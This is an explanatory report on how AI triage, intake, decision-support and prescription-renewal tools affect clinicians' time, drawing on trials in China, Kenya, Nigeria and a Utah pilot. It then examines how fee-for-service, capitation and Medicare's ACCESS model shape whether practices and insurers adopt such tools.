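Only about one in five of the people the checkers sent to emergency care would need it. If an emergency visit takes 40 minutes of clinicians' time and a GP visit takes 15, each unnecessary referral wastes 25 minutes. Across all 1,000 users, this over-triage would add an average of four minutes of clinicians' time per user, twice the review time in the earlier examples. If only 43% of people followed the advice to go to an emergency department, as in London, the average would fall to 1.7 minutes.

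Under-triage adds less work for clinicians in this example because emergencies are rare. If each missed case later needed two extra hours of care, the 12 missed emergencies would add 1.4 minutes per user. Some conditions would need far more than two hours, since a patient whose infection spreads to the blood may spend days in intensive care. The harm to the patient matters more than the added work.

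The checkers also asked about only 37% of the relevant "red flags", the symptoms that doctors use to rule out serious illness, while the GPs asked about 72%. Healthily did best among the checkers, at 60%, and the paper lists the company that makes it among its authors' affiliations. Healthily also asked roughly twice as many questions as the others, and people can give up on a long questionnaire before they reach any advice.

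Other products have made errors much more often. Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, cites a study of eTriage, which patients used on arrival at two British emergency departments. Compared with nurses' decisions, it over-triaged 59% of patients and under-triaged 10%. In a Nature Medicine study, ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health product, under-triaged 52% of emergencies and over-triaged about 65% of non-urgent cases. A system with error rates like these would send many people to doctors unnecessarily and keep away some who need care.

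### When people describe their own symptoms

Tests on written cases leave out the patient, who must decide what to tell the software and whether to believe it. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), ran a randomised experiment to measure how much this matters. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to act out at home and asked them to choose among five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

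When given the scenarios directly, the models chose the right course of action 56% of the time on average and named a relevant condition 95% of the time. People who used the models chose the right action no more than 44% of the time, about the same as the control group. They named a relevant condition less than 35% of the time, worse than the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

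In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but users often didn't include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in similar terms, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

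If people make about equally accurate decisions with a chatbot as with an internet search, the chatbot probably replaces the search more than it replaces a nurse's advice. Clinicians' workload would then change little, unless the chatbot made people more or less inclined to seek care overall. But the participants were acting, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully and take the answer more seriously.

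Much stronger models have since replaced all three that Bean and colleagues tested. In September 2025, Brown gave ten written cases to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and NHS 111 online, the rule-based web version of the phone line. Each got nine right. Both AI models recognised all five emergencies but sent a patient with a kidney infection to the emergency department when a GP could have treated it. NHS 111 online offered a patient with acute glaucoma a call from a nurse, when she needed emergency care to save her sight.

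Newer models have also overtaken these two. A score of nine out of ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 56% to almost 100%, and Brown wrote the cases and decided the correct answers alone. The number of questions asked may be more useful. NHS 111 online needed between eight and 22 questions for the cases it didn't send straight to an ambulance, whereas GPT-5 asked one question in one case and Gemini asked none. The models had little need to ask because the written cases already contained the important symptoms. More than half of the users in Bean's sample left out some of their important symptoms.

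## What happens to clinician time when AI does part of the visit

AI can also save clinicians time with patients who do need to see them, by taking over part of the visit. In a typical visit, the clinician takes a history, makes a diagnosis, chooses a plan, writes any prescription and follows up. Four systems divide these steps differently between AI and clinicians. PreA is a chatbot that questions patients before they see a hospital specialist in China. AI Consult comments on clinicians' decisions in Kenyan clinics. Care Connect, a service of the Boston health system Mass General Brigham, uses AI for intake before a remote doctor sees the patient. In Utah, the company Doctronic uses software to renew existing prescriptions.

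| Step | PreA | AI Consult | Care Connect | Doctronic renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | AI | Clinician, with AI checks | AI | AI |
| Diagnosis | AI suggests, specialist decides | Clinician, with AI checks | Doctor | Already made by the patient's own clinician |
| Plan | AI suggests, specialist decides | Clinician, with AI checks | Doctor | AI judges whether to continue it |
| Prescription | Specialist | Clinician, with AI checks | Doctor | AI, with a doctor's approval in the first phase |
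| Follow-up | Specialist | Clinician | Doctor | AI asks about side effects at the next renewal |

### A chatbot that takes the history first

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called PreA on 2,069 patients of 111 specialists at two teaching hospitals in western China. They randomly assigned patients to use the chatbot on their own, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist as usual. Those who used PreA typed or spoke to it for about three and a half minutes. It then wrote a report that the specialist read just before the consultation, with the patient's history, up to three possible diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment.

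| Average per patient | Usual care | PreA alone |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | 4.41 minutes | 3.14 minutes |
| Time the specialist spent reading the report | 0.07 minutes | 0.25 minutes |
| Ease of communication, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.99 |
| Doctor's attentiveness, rated by patients (out of 5) | 3.36 | 3.87 |
| Report's value for coordinating care, rated by specialists (out of 5) | 1.73 | 3.69 |

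Consultations were 29% shorter when patients used PreA. After accounting for the 15 seconds needed to read each report, specialists saved about 65 seconds per patient, or 24%. Consultations were just as short when patients used PreA without help, so hospitals could save specialists' time without having assistants help patients use it.

The ratings are weaker evidence than the times. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, which may have influenced their answers. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) points out that the specialists were comparing PreA's reports with almost nothing, since the usual report gave only the patient's age and sex. A good referral letter from a family doctor would have been a harder test. Still, patients found their doctors more attentive in a shorter visit, perhaps because the doctors already knew why the patients had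 come.

Specialists who took part saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who didn't, a difference of 15% (95% interval: 3% to 27%). Doctors were not randomly assigned, so faster doctors may have been more willing to join, but the time saved could explain most of the difference. The average specialist saw about 12 patients who had used PreA. Saving 65 seconds on each frees 13 minutes, enough for three more patients if all 12 came in one shift. Patients waited about the same time in both groups, a little over half an hour.

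These hospitals therefore seem to have used the time doctors saved on each patient to treat more people. PreA was designed to do the work of a primary care doctor who refers a patient to hospital. But many Chinese patients go straight to a hospital, so in this setting it mostly did work that would otherwise not have been done.

The saving may be a smaller share of longer visits. Saving the same 65 seconds with PreA would cut a 15-minute visit by only 7%, while a 24% saving would be more than three and a half minutes. The actual saving would depend on how much of the visit is spent taking the history, and doctors with 15 minutes probably spend a larger share of it on examination and discussion than doctors with four.

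The trial's main outcomes were consultation time and ratings, so it doesn't show whether patients got better. The researchers also checked whether specialists had simply adopted the software's conclusions. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish specialists' notes on patients who had used PreA from their notes on patients who hadn't. This is only modest reassurance, because many specialists left parts of their notes blank, and they saw the report on the patient's phone, which was meant to stop them from copying it.

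Doctors can also use the time saved to talk longer with the patient. Sorin and Klang describe a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which 100 primary care patients talked to AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, before their appointments. Clinicians said in interviews that they could check the information AMIE had collected and then spend more of the visit exploring concerns and giving advice.

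Intake software can also create work if its summary is wrong. In another study that Sorin and Klang cite, summaries by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, left out clinically relevant information from 47 of 100 emergency department notes. The task was to shorten existing notes, and newer models are much better, so the figure is a poor guide to intake errors today. But a doctor who has missed something because of a bad summary may start repeating every intake question.

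### Remote doctors behind an AI intake

Care Connect has 12 physicians, who work remotely and see patients after the AI has done the intake. It uses software from K Health, the company behind Tampa General Hospital's planned service.

A doctor still sees every patient in these services, so whether they add to supply depends largely on how many patients each doctor can see. If Care Connect achieved PreA's 24% time saving, its 12 physicians could see about as many patients as 16 could without AI. This would add capacity in a health system that can't recruit four more doctors, but replace hiring in one that can. Patients in the second system would see the same service whether it hired the doctors or used AI.

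Many Doctronic users never reach a doctor. The company's chatbot is free and anonymous, and anyone who wants a doctor can pay $39 for a video visit. Doctronic told Utah officials that the chatbot had handled more than 14 million chats. Adam Oskowitz, a doctor and co-founder of the company, expects that handing over routine tasks such as ordering and analysing tests will let doctors manage thousands more patients, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). A doctor responsible for 3,500 people who took on another 3,000 would have a little over half as much time for each of them. PreA's results fall far short of supporting a change that large, because taking the history is only one part of the work.

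### AI that checks the clinician's decisions

AI Consult works alongside the clinician, reviewing each visit as they type. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, built it into its electronic medical record. A green mark means it found no problem, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert blocks the next step until the clinician has read it. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and do much of the work that doctors do elsewhere.

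The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who read the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. The researchers worked for Penda and for OpenAI, which made the underlying model.

But visits took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes in the AI group and 13.0 in the other group. At those lengths, a clinician with eight hours of appointments would see 29 patients instead of 37. The clinician still does every step of the visit and now also has to read and answer the software's comments.

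A later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics found no clear benefit to patients and no large increase in consultation time. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups.

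The randomised trial is the better guide to consultation time, although its researchers didn't decide to compare times until after the trial. Clinicians may also have become quicker with the tool. During the first study, the share of their visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, so they had fewer interruptions.

An AI adviser can still save time later if it prevents return visits. The trial's best estimate was five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If each failure took an hour of extra care, preventing five would save an average of 18 seconds per patient. That could offset the time a clinician takes to glance at a yellow bell, but not three extra minutes per visit.

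*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI improved records more than care, in this case at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after reading comments from an AI model. They changed their prescriptions for more than half the patients. Academic physicians who later read some of the notes preferred the revised plans. Physicians at the clinics, who examined and treated the same patients, saw little or no improvement in the diagnoses or treatment.

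The on-site physicians' view should count for more, because they had information that the notes lacked. The health workers' use of laboratory tests also changed, without clearly helping. With AI advice, they ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more tests for anaemia and urinary infections that did. The tests didn't detect significantly more illness overall, and each additional test takes staff time.

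AI advice may still be worth having where the clinician has little training. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers with AI wrote more complete notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, for about four cents per patient. Such advice could save doctors' time without shortening any visit if it let clinical officers or nurse practitioners handle cases that now go to doctors, but neither study tested that use.

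### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah's pilot goes furthest towards removing the clinician. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions that pharmacies have filled.
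3. The chatbot asks why the patient takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the software sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy. If they don't, it passes the case to a doctor.

Doctronic's software can renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines, excluding controlled substances and injections, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to one of the company's doctors.

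The written agreement sets out three phases of review by doctors. For the first 250 patients, a doctor must approve every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, doctors review every decision afterwards, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) reports that company executives described a different schedule, in which doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine and then a random 10%. The difference matters for workload because doctors still review every decision in the second phase of the written agreement.

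In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. The software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, which summarises the state's data sheet, the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result.

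Some accounts instead give 97%, the share of cases in which at least one of two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that the second doctor reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information. The 91% is the fairer measure of agreement, because the company sought a second opinion only when the first went against the software. But the second doctor usually disagreed with the first, so part of the 9% reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

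Of every 100 requests, the software recommended 72 for renewal, and a doctor would have questioned six of those. It referred the other 28 to a doctor, though doctors thought nine of these didn't need one. Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can adjust the system to approve more. The state's AI office welcomed the software's caution and said it was in no hurry for that to change.

During the first phase, doctors looked at all 100 requests, so the pilot hadn't yet reduced the number of decisions they made. In the third phase they would see the 28 difficult cases and a sample of four to seven others, or about a third of the total. If the company also eliminated the nine unnecessary referrals, they would see about a quarter. The time they spend would fall by less than the number of cases, because the cases they still saw would be harder than average.

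The pilot began in January 2026, and doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July. If this phase ends at 250 patients, either fewer than ten people a week had used the service or the phase had continued past that number. The results come from Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review.

About three months in, the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit. The office planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

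Legion, another company in Utah, faces a stricter test. The Utah Department of Commerce requires doctors to agree with Legion's software on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both fall short. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 Utah had four such pilots and two large local health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

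How much clinician time an AI renewal saves depends on what would have happened otherwise. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that in ordinary primary care, a clinician covering for a colleague often works through a queue of refill requests and spends little time on each. Software that replaces this saves a minute or two, many times a day. It saves far more when the patient would have needed an appointment. The memo also cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Some of them would otherwise have stopped taking their medicine, so renewing it would help them without saving any clinician time.

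### What limits the saving when AI diagnoses well

Diagnostic skill is often no longer the reason a visit needs a clinician. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in Science of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, and summarised it in *Building Medical Superintelligence*. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked on the same simulated cases, choosing which questions to ask and which tests to order. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

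A simulation can supply the result of any examination or test on request, but in a clinic someone has to carry it out, for example by pressing on the patient's abdomen. Software can determine that a woman with a sore throat needs a swab, which may save a doctor's time, but a nurse or pharmacist still has to take the swab. Patients also have to turn up for tests and wait for the results.

Even a renewal can depend on findings that the patient can't report. The Utah office's memo lists several that a database of filled prescriptions doesn't contain, including kidney function, recent blood pressure readings, and diagnoses made since the last prescription. The office concedes that such information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly treats. It defends the software by noting that telehealth doctors and pharmacists already renew medicines without a full record.

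The office's solution would use up some of the doctors' time that automated renewal saves. It proposed that patients taking certain blood thinners see a physician about 90 days after starting with the service and twice a year from then on. At 15 minutes each, the two visits in the first year would take half an hour of a doctor's time, compared with eight minutes for four quick renewals at two minutes each. The rule would add no time for patients who would have seen their own doctor twice that year anyway. For other patients, the safer version of automated renewal could take more of doctors' time than the old paperwork did. In its memo, the office also proposed a similar visit, along with a blood test, for people taking chlorthalidone, a common blood pressure drug.

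Liability affects how carefully doctors check the software's work. Doctronic's terms of service said the company could not be held liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah office asked Doctronic to drop the malpractice clause and not to apply the cap to renewals. Fortune reports that the company has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. The agreement protects a doctor whose name appears on an automated renewal from action by the state's licensing division, but patients can still sue. A doctor who might have to defend a renewal in court has good reason to read the whole conversation before signing, which could take longer than renewing the prescription unaided.

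Clinicians can trust AI advice too little or too much. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officers' response was unjustified in 72% of cases. The clinics therefore spent time and money on good advice without getting its full benefit. But about 4% of the alerts were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree, so a clinician who followed them all would sometimes have harmed a patient.

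High accuracy claims can mislead clinicians about how much to trust a product. Fortune repeats Doctronic's statement that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. According to the company's proposal to the state, that figure comes from comparing treatment plans in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The top diagnosis matched in 81% of those visits. The comparison did not test how well the software renews prescriptions for long-term illness.

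Review time depends partly on whether the reviewing doctor will also see the patient. PreA's specialists needed only 15 seconds because they were about to see the patient and could correct any mistake. A doctor who approves a renewal without meeting the patient must rely entirely on the record and has no later visit in which to catch an error. Software that removes most of the visit may therefore need the slowest review.

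Careful review may also add less to safety as the software improves. On the hardest cases in Microsoft's study, a physician who trusted their own judgement over MAI-DxO's answers would often have replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one. Doctors could instead check a sample, as Utah plans to do, and concentrate on errors they can catch, such as a missing blood test or a patient too unwell for an online service. At two minutes per check, checking 10% of renewals would take an average of 12 seconds per renewal. Moving from full review to sampling would save far more of doctors' time than making the software better at diagnosis.

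## What payers reward

A practice that checked only one in ten of its software's decisions would save its doctors a lot of time, but whether it wants that time depends on whether it is paid per visit (fee-for-service) or per patient (capitation). An insurer that owns the software gains whenever a member doesn't need to see a doctor.

### One tool and three sets of accounts

In this invented example, a practice has five doctors and 10,000 patients, who make 20,000 requests for care a year. Each request now leads to a visit. The practice takes in $2 million a year, pays its doctors $280,000 each and spends $500,000 on everything else, which leaves the owners $100,000. For $40,000 a year, it can buy an AI triage tool that resolves a fifth of the requests, or 4,000 a year, as many as one doctor handles. The example leaves out review time.

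| Arrangement | What happens to the freed time | Change in yearly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service, $100 a visit | Slots stay empty | Practice loses $440,000 |
| Fee-for-service | One doctor leaves | Practice loses $160,000 |
| Fee-for-service | Similar visits fill the slots | Practice loses $40,000 |
| Fee-for-service | Visits that pay $120 fill the slots | Practice gains $40,000 |
| Capitation, $200 a patient | Doctors give longer visits | Practice loses $40,000 |
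| Capitation | One doctor leaves | Practice gains $240,000 |
| Capitation | 2,500 more patients join | Practice gains $325,000 |
| Insurer owns the tool and pays $100 a visit | Slots stay empty | Insurer gains $560,000, practice loses $400,000 |

A waiting list protects the fee-for-service practice from losing income, but it gives the owners no reason to buy the tool. They were already earning $2 million from a full schedule, and with the tool they earn the same but also pay for software. They gain only if the new visits pay at least $110 each and take no longer than the old ones. A practice like this would either use AI triage to replace sore throat visits with better-paid work or not use it at all.

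Under capitation the same tool is very profitable, though not if the doctors use the freed time for longer visits. The largest gain comes from a longer patient list, which leaves less of the doctors' time for each patient. (The table assumes that the practice's other costs and the price of the tool grow by a quarter along with the list.)

The insurer's gain assumes that each avoided visit also saves $50 in tests and prescriptions. That gain disappears if the practice fills the empty slots with other members of the same plan, because the insurer then pays for those visits. Insurers therefore gain least from AI triage in places where patients are queuing for care, even though it would help patients most there.

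Most American practices deal with several payers at once. In the invented practice, losing a doctor becomes profitable only when capitation covers more than 40% of patients, because below that the lost fees exceed the saved salary. People from health systems, insurers and technology companies described a similar problem at a May 2026 workshop, according to *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026) by the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), which assesses digital health products. They thought it impractical to redesign care for only some of a practice's patients, and said that savings often arrive late and go to organisations that didn't pay for the technology.

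Some evidence suggests that the capitation rows overstate how quickly practices will act. PHTI cites a survey of 276 organisations with accountable care contracts, which let groups of providers keep part of any saving they make for an insurer. Only a third had adopted digital technology for a common, high-priority chronic condition, and they used it alongside ordinary care instead of replacing it. A former executive of one such organisation blamed clinicians' resistance to changing how they work. The survey covered tools for long-term illness, however, and managers may find software that can handle a whole contact by itself more attractive.

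### Capitation in England

English general practice is the largest nearby example of capitation. A practice's main income is the "global sum", which was about £120 per patient in 2025–26, weighted for age, sex and other signs of need. Most practices belong to partners, GPs who work there and keep what remains after paying staff and other costs. A partner who can resolve more requests without an appointment can hire fewer salaried doctors or go home earlier. This probably helps explain why so many practices tried "telephone first".

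The contract also encourages practices to use software for first contact with patients. Since October 2025 it has required them to accept non-urgent online requests throughout the working day. That tends to increase the number of requests while the payment per patient stays the same, so practices want a cheap way to sort them.

The global sum doesn't cover hospital care. If a cautious triage tool sends a patient to an emergency department unnecessarily, another part of the NHS pays for the visit and the practice may save an appointment. An English practice could therefore be content with a tool that increases the NHS's total workload. An organisation that received one fixed sum for all of a patient's care would have to pay for the unnecessary visit itself.

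Payment rules can strongly affect whom GP practices hire, as England has shown. A national scheme reimburses groups of practices for employing pharmacists, physiotherapists and other staff, but it didn't cover GPs until October 2024. Until then, a practice that needed help could get a pharmacist at the NHS's expense or pay for a doctor itself. If the NHS supplies triage software centrally, practices will face a similar choice.

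### What an American practice can bill for

A fee-for-service practice could also profit from AI triage by billing for the software's work. Medicare sets most of its fees by giving each service a number of relative value units, which reflect the clinician's work, the practice's costs and malpractice insurance. It then multiplies the units by a dollar amount called the conversion factor. Blake (2026) reports in *New Medicare rule will cut pay for doctors* that the conversion factor for most doctors will fall from about $33.40 to $32.63 in 2027. The fee for a visit worth three units would drop from $100.20 to $97.89, and a practice would need 2.4% more visits to earn the same.

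The payment formula doesn't readily cover a conversation that takes no clinician time. A service generally needs a billing code before a payer can pay for it, and most codes for doctors' work come from the American Medical Association (AMA). The AMA sorts AI services into assistive, augmentative and autonomous, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains in *When AI Becomes Part of Medicine*. Assistive software flags something for the doctor, augmentative software analyses it, and autonomous software reaches a conclusion without a doctor's involvement at the time. An autonomous code has existed since 2021 for software that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease. That single test has a clear answer, so it is much easier to define and price than an open-ended conversation about symptoms.

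In July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed a payment category called Software as a Medical Service. It would initially cover 36 codes, according to Becker's *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software*. CMS said it struggles to price products whose value lies in an algorithm, and it worried about vendors that charge for each use. The College of American Pathologists' *CMS proposes new payment framework for diagnostic software* (2026) describes the category as including diagnostic and decision-support tools, so the category is a poor fit for a chatbot that tells a patient to rest at home.

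*Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that CMS recognised Software as a Medical Service in a payment rule in November and published a roadmap the same month. The roadmap proposes paying for AI by results in chronic disease management, prevention, screening and lifestyle coaching. AI would start with lower-risk uses and gain autonomy as evidence accumulates. The roadmap doesn't create a fee for AI triage, and Bettelheim notes that there is still no standard way to get paid for medical AI. Health systems have so far preferred administrative AI, which brings more reliable financial returns.

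### Pricing a cheaper provider

Medicare already pays less for visits with a cheaper provider, the nurse practitioner (NP). When NPs bill under their own names, Medicare pays 85% of the physician's fee, or about $83 for the visit that pays a physician $97.89. NPs earn on average 43% as much as family doctors, according to HRSA. A practice that gives the visit to an NP therefore receives 15% less but pays 57% less in wages for the same hours, so the employer keeps most of the savings and Medicare gets a modest discount.

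The same discount would be far too small for software. If Medicare paid 85% of a doctor's fee for an AI contact that costs a dollar or two, nearly all of the $83 payment would be profit, and companies would have a strong incentive to produce as many contacts as possible.

Under Medicare's "incident to" rules, a practice can avoid the 15% discount and bill an NP's follow-up visit at the full physician rate if a physician began the treatment and supervises it. A similar rule for AI would make signing off AI contacts far more lucrative than seeing patients. A doctor who works 40 hours a week can see 160 patients for 15 minutes each, which brings in about $15,700 at $97.89 a visit. If Medicare paid the same fee for a two-minute review, the doctor could sign off 1,200 AI contacts a week and bring in about $117,000. Participants in PHTI's workshop feared a milder version of this, in which AI shortens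 visits, fees stay the same, and total spending rises.

About half of American states have telehealth payment parity laws, which require private insurers to pay as much for a remote visit as for the same visit in person. Supporters argue that a doctor's time is worth the same on video, and that practices still paying rent would lose money if they offered video visits at a lower rate. The risk is that the price stays above the cost, as it did in Sweden, where regions paid online doctors about twice what their time cost.

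Parity laws generally concern care from licensed clinicians, so a doctor who joins a video call after an AI has taken the history can claim the in-person rate, but a chatbot working alone can't. The intake software PreA shortened consultations in China by 24%. Those consultations were much shorter than 15 minutes, but if software cut a 15-minute video visit by the same proportion, the doctor could earn almost a third more per hour by seeing more patients. Parity therefore favours designs that keep a clinician in the visit, if only briefly.

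### Medicare's ACCESS model

ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) is the most developed American attempt to pay for technology by results. The voluntary test began on 5 July 2026 and runs until 30 June 2036. CMS (2025) introduced it because payment had "not kept pace with technology-enabled care". Nearly 200 organisations are taking part (O'Reilly, *CMS ACCESS Model launches in July*). They treat traditional Medicare patients with long-term conditions, so the model covers little of the work that AI triage does with new problems.

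CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* lists the most an organisation can earn per patient:

| Conditions | First 12 months | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, or at least two related risks such as prediabetes and obesity | $360 | $180 |
| Diabetes, kidney disease or diseased arteries | $420 | $210 |
| Chronic muscle or joint pain | $180 | None |
| Depression or anxiety | $180 | $90 |

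CMS pays half of the amount in monthly instalments and withholds the rest until the 12 months are over. The organisation gets full payment if at least half of its patients have met all their targets. For blood pressure, the target is an upper reading below 130 or a drop of 15 points. If only 40% of patients succeed, the organisation earns 40 ÷ 50, or 80%, of the full amount. CMS counts patients who drop out as failures, but poor results can't reduce the payment by more than half.

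A second penalty discourages duplicate care. According to CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*, an organisation loses up to 25% of the payment if more than 10% of its patients start certain services elsewhere for the same condition, such as a new physical therapy assessment for back pain. CMS applies only the larger of the two penalties. This gives an organisation some reason to keep its patients away from other clinicians, although patients can still see whomever they like and Medicare still pays for that care.

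The rules allow extensive use of AI. CMS accepts "technology-led, clinician-supervised" treatment, in which software delivers the care and a clinician oversees it. Each organisation must appoint a physician as medical director and comply with state licensing law, but the payment rules don't specify the type or intensity of contact, beyond requiring that it be clinically appropriate. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) pilot that lets some developers use devices the FDA hasn't yet authorised. Patients must give additional consent, and the developers must collect data on safety and performance.

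The prices cover little of a doctor's time. At HRSA's average earnings, a family doctor costs about $135 an hour in salary alone. The $180 a year for a patient with depression would buy 80 minutes of that doctor's time, leaving nothing for software or administration, and the $360 for high blood pressure would buy two hours and forty minutes. An organisation that waives the patient's share of the bill, as the model allows, receives a fifth less. Nobody can provide conventional weekly therapy at these rates, so organisations will have to rely on software, cheaper staff or very brief contact with clinicians.

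An organisation that has reached the 50% threshold earns no more money for helping another patient, though doing so would improve its place in the results that CMS will publish. The patients who still need help by then are probably those whom software alone has not helped and who would gain most from a doctor's attention.

ACCESS pays the patient's own doctor to stay involved. According to CMS, a doctor who reads an organisation's update and records what they did about it can bill about $30, up to roughly $100 a year. This pays about as well per hour as ordinary visits at $97.89 each if it takes five minutes, but less than half as well if it takes ten. The American Academy of Family Physicians gave ACCESS cautious support in *CMS announces tech-driven alternative payment model* (2025).

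Vaidya (2026) reports in *CMS to add more chronic conditions to ACCESS model in 2027* that CMS will add lung disease, addiction and help with quitting tobacco that year. Bettelheim reports that the administration also wants to extend the model to primary care. That will be difficult. CMS can tie payment to a blood pressure reading, but most sore throats get better whatever anyone does, so paying for recovery would mostly reward luck. The first patients finish their 12 months in July 2027. A small share of people who try to enrol are randomly assigned to a control group, so it should be possible to tell whether ACCESS reduces patients' use of other care.

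### What vendors sell to health plans

Companies that sell AI triage to insurers advertise avoided care. *Beyond legacy care*, Counsel Health's white paper for health plans, describes a "front door" that an insurer can put inside its own app under its own brand. The software steers members to doctors in the insurer's network and to services the plan covers. Counsel claims it resolves 96% of members' concerns without escalation, cuts emergency visits by 24%, and saves $381 a year for each member who uses it, "based on care avoided".

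The white paper doesn't explain how Counsel calculated these figures, and they are hard to reconcile. Americans average about half an emergency visit a year, and Counsel says a typical one costs $750. A 24% reduction would save about $90 per person. The other $290 would have to come from visits to doctors and other care, or from members who use emergency departments far more than average. People who choose to use a new service may also differ from those who don't. The 96% is also a poor measure of savings, because members may never have taken a concern the software "resolved" to a doctor.

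Still, the pitch shows that the customer is paying for avoided care. An employer that pays its workers' medical bills directly has the same interest as an insurer, and also gains if a worker doesn't need a morning off for an appointment.

### Fewer clinicians or more bills

Critics fear that payers will use AI to ration access to clinicians, and payers do have an incentive to do so. If the insurer in the invented example made its tool strict enough to turn away another 1,000 requests a year, it would save $150,000. If 20 of the people turned away became ill enough to need $5,000 of hospital care each, the insurer would pay $100,000 and still be $50,000 ahead. It would save even more if some of them had changed insurers by then.

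Insurers restrict care when a computer system helps them decide what to approve. A US Senate investigation reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare, the country's largest health insurer, denied 22.7% of requests for post-hospital care in its private Medicare plans in 2022, up from 10.9% in 2020. The company was automating more of its reviews during that time, though that doesn't prove that automation caused the rise. In January 2026 Medicare itself began a test in six states in which technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain procedures and earn a share of the spending they prevent. A clinician must still make any decision to refuse a request.

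Both cases concern permission for treatment, and patients can't easily get treated without it. Triage advice is a much weaker barrier while people can book a doctor anyway. In London, for example, about half of NHS 111's callers didn't follow its advice. Triage advice would become a serious barrier if a plan refused to pay for any visit that its software hadn't recommended. American insurers must also spend at least 80% or 85% of most premiums on care and quality improvement, so they can't keep everything they save.

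The opposite fear is that providers will use AI to bill for more care. CMS warns that extending fee-for-service to this kind of care risks significant cost inflation, because fee-for-service rewards volume and software can supply far more of it than clinicians can. The investment research firm PitchBook forecast that AI would raise medical costs by a cumulative $5.9 trillion by the late 2030s, according to Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026). That forecast depends on how much new illness AI finds and how much of it doctors treat. PitchBook expects savings only once payment is tied to results.

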